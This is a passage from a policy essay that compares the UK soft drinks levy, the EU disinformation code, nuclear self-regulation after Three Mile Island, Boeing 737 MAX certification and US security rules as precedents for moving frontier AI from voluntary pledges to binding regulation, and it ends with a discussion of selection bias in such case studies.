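| Soft drinks subject to the levy | Tax | 2015–2020 | −46% |
| All food in the programme | Voluntary aim of −20% | 2015–2020 | −3.5% |
| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary aim of −20% | 2015–2020 | −14.9% |
| Chocolate | Voluntary aim of −20% | 2015–2020 | −0.9% |
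| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary aim of −20% | 2017–2020 | −29.7% |
| Packaged yogurt drinks | Voluntary aim of −20% | 2017–2020 | −7.1% |
| Blended juices | Voluntary aim of −5% | 2017–2020 | −2.8% |

The total amount of sugar in the levied drinks fell by about 34%, even though their sales rose by 21.3%. The total amount of sugar in the foods rose by 7.1%, partly because people bought more food to eat at home during the pandemic. Some of the voluntary progress also had little to do with recipes. Sweet spreads improved by 10.1%, largely because people bought more peanut butter.

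A good part of the difference between 46% and 3.5% probably comes from the products and not the rules, because drinks are easier to change. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in lemonade with sweetener, but sugar also gives a biscuit its bulk and texture. The milk drinks support this explanation, since they were exempt from the levy and their producers still cut sugar by more than the government had asked.

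However, the government had warned milk-drink producers that it might end their exemption from the tax if they made too little progress. Being a drink helped but didn't guarantee success, since other drinks with voluntary targets did much worse. The *SDIL Extension Policy Briefing*, by the campaign group Action on Sugar, reports that only five of eleven categories of juice and milk drinks met their targets. The average milkshake sold in cafés and restaurants had 12.7% more sugar in 2020 than in 2017.

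Soft drink companies also acted before they owed any tax. Several large ones sped up their recipe changes once the UK government announced the levy, according to its *Soft Drinks Industry Levy summary of responses*. By 2019, about 65% of the drinks above the 5-gram threshold had dropped below it. As a result, the levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million, according to the government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

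Companies had little reason to cut sugar much further once their drinks were under the threshold. Drinks with between 4.5 and 4.9 grams now make up 11% of sales, and the average cut grew only from 46% in 2020 to 47% in 2024. The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028 and tax sweetened milk drinks too. Any AI law with a numerical threshold would create the same incentive. If heavier duties begin at 10^26 training operations, some developers will stop just below that, at 9 × 10^25.

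### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation is the closest precedent for its AI code, because it began as a voluntary commitment and later became a way to show compliance with a law. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign it in 2018. The Commission found their reporting inconsistent and asked for a stronger code, which took effect in 2022 with 44 commitments and detailed indicators for measuring them. Twitter, now called X, withdrew in 2023.

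On July 1, 2025, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. In the terms used for AI, it moved from a pledge to government to a government-backed code. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have made, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark to judge whether a platform has reduced the risks it creates.

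Companies shortened their lists of commitments just before this happened. The large platforms signed up to an average of about 77 measures each in 2022 but only 53 in January 2025, a drop of 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025). Measures that support fact-checkers fell by 64%. Google dropped all of them for its search engine and YouTube, and Microsoft cut its commitments by about half. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking commitments on condition that its competitors did the same, much as OpenAI's framework depends on its rivals' conduct.

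Companies' stated reasons suggest that the prospect of audits mattered. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" and argued that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It also said fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation as high risk. The code let each platform choose which measures to adopt, so a company could drop any that an auditor might find missing and still remain a signatory.

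Politics may explain part of the retreat. In the same month, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, where a new administration was hostile to such programs. But politics doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Meta kept most of its European fact-checking commitments while Google and Microsoft dropped theirs.

It is harder to tell how much the platforms' conduct changed. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, found that some platforms had ignored the commitments for years before formally abandoning them. In those cases the new list matched the platforms' existing conduct more closely. But EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) says that Google announced in June 2025 that it would remove fact-checks from its search results, a change users could see. Fact-checkers have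 a financial interest in these commitments, because platforms pay some of them for their work. The platforms still publish reports under the code, but they write those reports themselves. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the latest round.

The AI code is less exposed to this kind of retreat in one respect, because a developer signs whole chapters, as xAI did, and can't strike out only the measure it finds most expensive. The AI Act was also already law when the code appeared, so companies knew from the beginning that a regulator would use it. However, each signatory writes its own safety framework, including the risk tiers, and could trim that instead. The AI Office would notice only if officials compared successive versions closely.

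A company that withdraws from either code is still bound by the underlying law. The Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act two years after X left the disinformation code, though for other breaches.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry moved in the opposite direction, adding self-regulation to a strict licensing system. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could already suspend or revoke reactor operators' licences. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sent teams of experienced engineers, some borrowed from other operators, to evaluate each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

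INPO couldn't fine anyone, but a bad grade could be expensive. According to *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from the industry outlet World Nuclear News, the operators' collective insurance company took the grades into account when it set premiums, and in INPO's first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them. Federal law also made every operator contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Rees judged this system a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of it.

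The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could and couldn't do alone. In December 1984 its evaluators warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that performance was declining. They returned ahead of schedule in December 1985 and gave the plant the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, met privately with the company's leaders in April 1986. In late 1986 the grade improved by one step.

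On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from six engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without result. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had identified a management problem 27 months before the shutdown but had not managed to fix it.

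INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board that the fault lay with senior management, which had blamed the operators. He asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and every director. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). Within months the president had resigned and the chief executive had retired. The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

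The NRC forced the company to act, but INPO may have demanded deeper changes. Pate had told the directors that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last without changes in the company's leadership. An official deciding only whether a plant was safe to restart might not have insisted on new leadership.

The regulator was not very consistent. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years while letting others with similar problems keep running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the NRC for responding much more mildly to sleeping staff in 2007. Even an unpredictable power to close plants seems to have made companies take INPO's warnings seriously, but they may not have known what would lead to a shutdown.

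After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarizes its reasoning: the worst company can ruin the whole industry's reputation, every company needs the government's permission to operate, and industry has expertise that officials can't match. One frontier developer can also ruin the reputation of the rest, and developers also have expertise that officials lack. But most of them don't need a licence, and no common insurer charges them more for a bad safety grade. They also have more reason to hide problems from one another, because they compete for customers and American electricity companies of the 1980s mostly did not.

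### Aircraft certification and Boeing

A strong statute can fail when officials let the company do too much of the checking. American law requires state approval of new airliners, forbidding manufacturers to sell a new type until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, and for decades it has authorized some manufacturers' employees to do so on its behalf.

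Until 2009, the FAA appointed individual engineers who worked for Boeing but dealt directly with the agency. That year, Boeing began choosing and managing the employees who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, which had software that could push its nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge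 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency.

The FAA had ample power to demand information, refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft, but it lacked people independent of Boeing who knew enough to ask about the software. A 2020 law restored the FAA's right to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with them.

INPO's evaluators also came from industry, but the company they were evaluating didn't choose or pay them. Gujarat's pollution auditors likewise reported more honestly when factories stopped hiring them. A law that required state approval of AI models, but let developers' own staff run and interpret the tests, would be at the highest level of state involvement and could still fail the way certification did at Boeing.

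Delegation can work. No American airline had a crash that killed dozens of people between February 2009 and January 2025, although manufacturers' employees were checking much of the work throughout. Regulators of complicated products can hardly avoid some delegation, so their practical choice is which questions to decide themselves.

### Security rules in other American industries

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in American rules that make companies protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. The report covers electricity, chemicals, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and three kinds of government contracting.

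The US electricity industry moved directly from voluntary to binding reliability standards. After a blackout in 1965 cut off about 30 million people, the industry created a council to promote reliability. Some companies did not fully follow the council's standards, and it had no power to enforce them. The council asked for that power, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. A company that had invested in reliability could still lose power because of a careless neighbor, so it had reason to want a law. Careful AI developers may have a similar reason to support binding rules.

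In health care and defense, officials moved from relying on organizations' self-assessments to checking them. For years the health department relied mainly on organizations' own assessments of how they protected patients' records. When it audited a sample, it found widespread non-compliance and many organizations without basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, a standard protection against stolen passwords. It now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. The rules were already legally binding in both cases, so the audits exposed a failure to check compliance rather than a lack of legal force.

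Legal powers can also weaken. The number of people investigating breaches of health privacy fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60, while complaints rose. Security approval for cloud services took so long that some federal agencies used unapproved services instead. Congress let the law on security at high-risk chemical sites expire in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce its standards there. This is a rare example of an industry moving to a lower level of state involvement, and a study of what those sites did next would be valuable.

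Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime works less well if it lacks capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks or a means of enforcement. Their conclusion is plausible, but they acknowledge that there is too little data to say which approach produces the best security. Their cases are better evidence of how rules fail than of how much a well-designed rule achieves.

### Conditions that recur

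In several of these industries, companies acted when a specific and costly rule became likely, often before it applied. Drink companies changed their recipes two years before the levy began, and carmakers introduced cleaner models before anyone could fine them. A general fear of regulation had less effect. Throughout the early 2000s, carmakers knew that the EU might legislate, but they had no date, individual targets or known fine.

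Responsibility also had to fall on a particular company. Each carmaker could leave the collective target of 1998 to the others, but from 2012 each had its own limit to meet. Frontier AI pledges already name individual companies, which is an advantage, but much of it is lost when the companies promise to "work toward" a shared goal.

Companies responded to whatever officials measured. Measurement helped when it was close to the harm, as with grams of sugar, and helped much less when it was a laboratory test that companies could prepare for. Independent checking mattered even under binding rules, because health organizations' self-assessments and approvals by Boeing's own employees both missed serious problems.

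| Industry | What changed | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cars | Pledge to binding limit, 2009 | Official emissions fell twice as fast; road emissions fell far less | Oil prices, car taxes and recession |
| British soft drinks | No specific rule to a levy, 2018 | Sugar content fell by 46% | Sweeteners make drinks easy to change |
| Online platforms in the EU | Pledge to government-backed code, 2025 | Commitments fell by 31% | A change in American politics |
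| US nuclear power | Industry evaluations added to licensing, 1979 | Early warnings, but a government order closed Peach Bottom | The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island |
| US aircraft | More checking by Boeing's own staff, 2009 | Officials missed a dangerous design change | Boeing also withheld information |
| US electricity grid | Voluntary to mandatory standards, 2005 | Power to penalize companies that ignored standards | No measured effect on security |

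### How the choice of cases can mislead

These histories probably make voluntary codes look worse than they are. Governments tend to replace voluntary codes that have failed, so industries with successful codes seldom appear in a study of industries that moved to binding rules. Suppose 100 industries have voluntary codes, and 60 of the codes work. Governments then pass laws for 36 of the 40 failures and for four of the successes. A historian who studied only the 40 industries with new laws would find that voluntary codes had failed in 90% of them, although the failure rate across all 100 industries was 40%.

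Payment cards are one such overlooked case. Card companies wrote their own security standard, which merchants and banks must meet, and the industry still runs it. The standard has flaws. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses. But it has lasted without becoming a federal regulation, partly because every company in the system loses from fraud.

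A law can look more effective than it is because legislatures often act after an unusually bad year. If an industry averages 10 serious accidents a year and a law follows a year with 18, the next year will probably be closer to 10 whether or not the law does anything. Disasters have the opposite effect on state approval, making it look less effective than it is. Boeing's case is famous because two aircraft crashed, while the designs that FAA engineers corrected are rarely written about.

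The best protection against choosing cases for their results is to choose one before its result is known. British milk drinks will move from a voluntary aim to the levy in January 2028, and their sugar content fell by 32.4% between 2017 and 2024. The government has published a forecast that 65% of the sales newly subject to the levy will drop below the threshold. If producers made their easy cuts under the voluntary programme, the actual share should be well below 65%.
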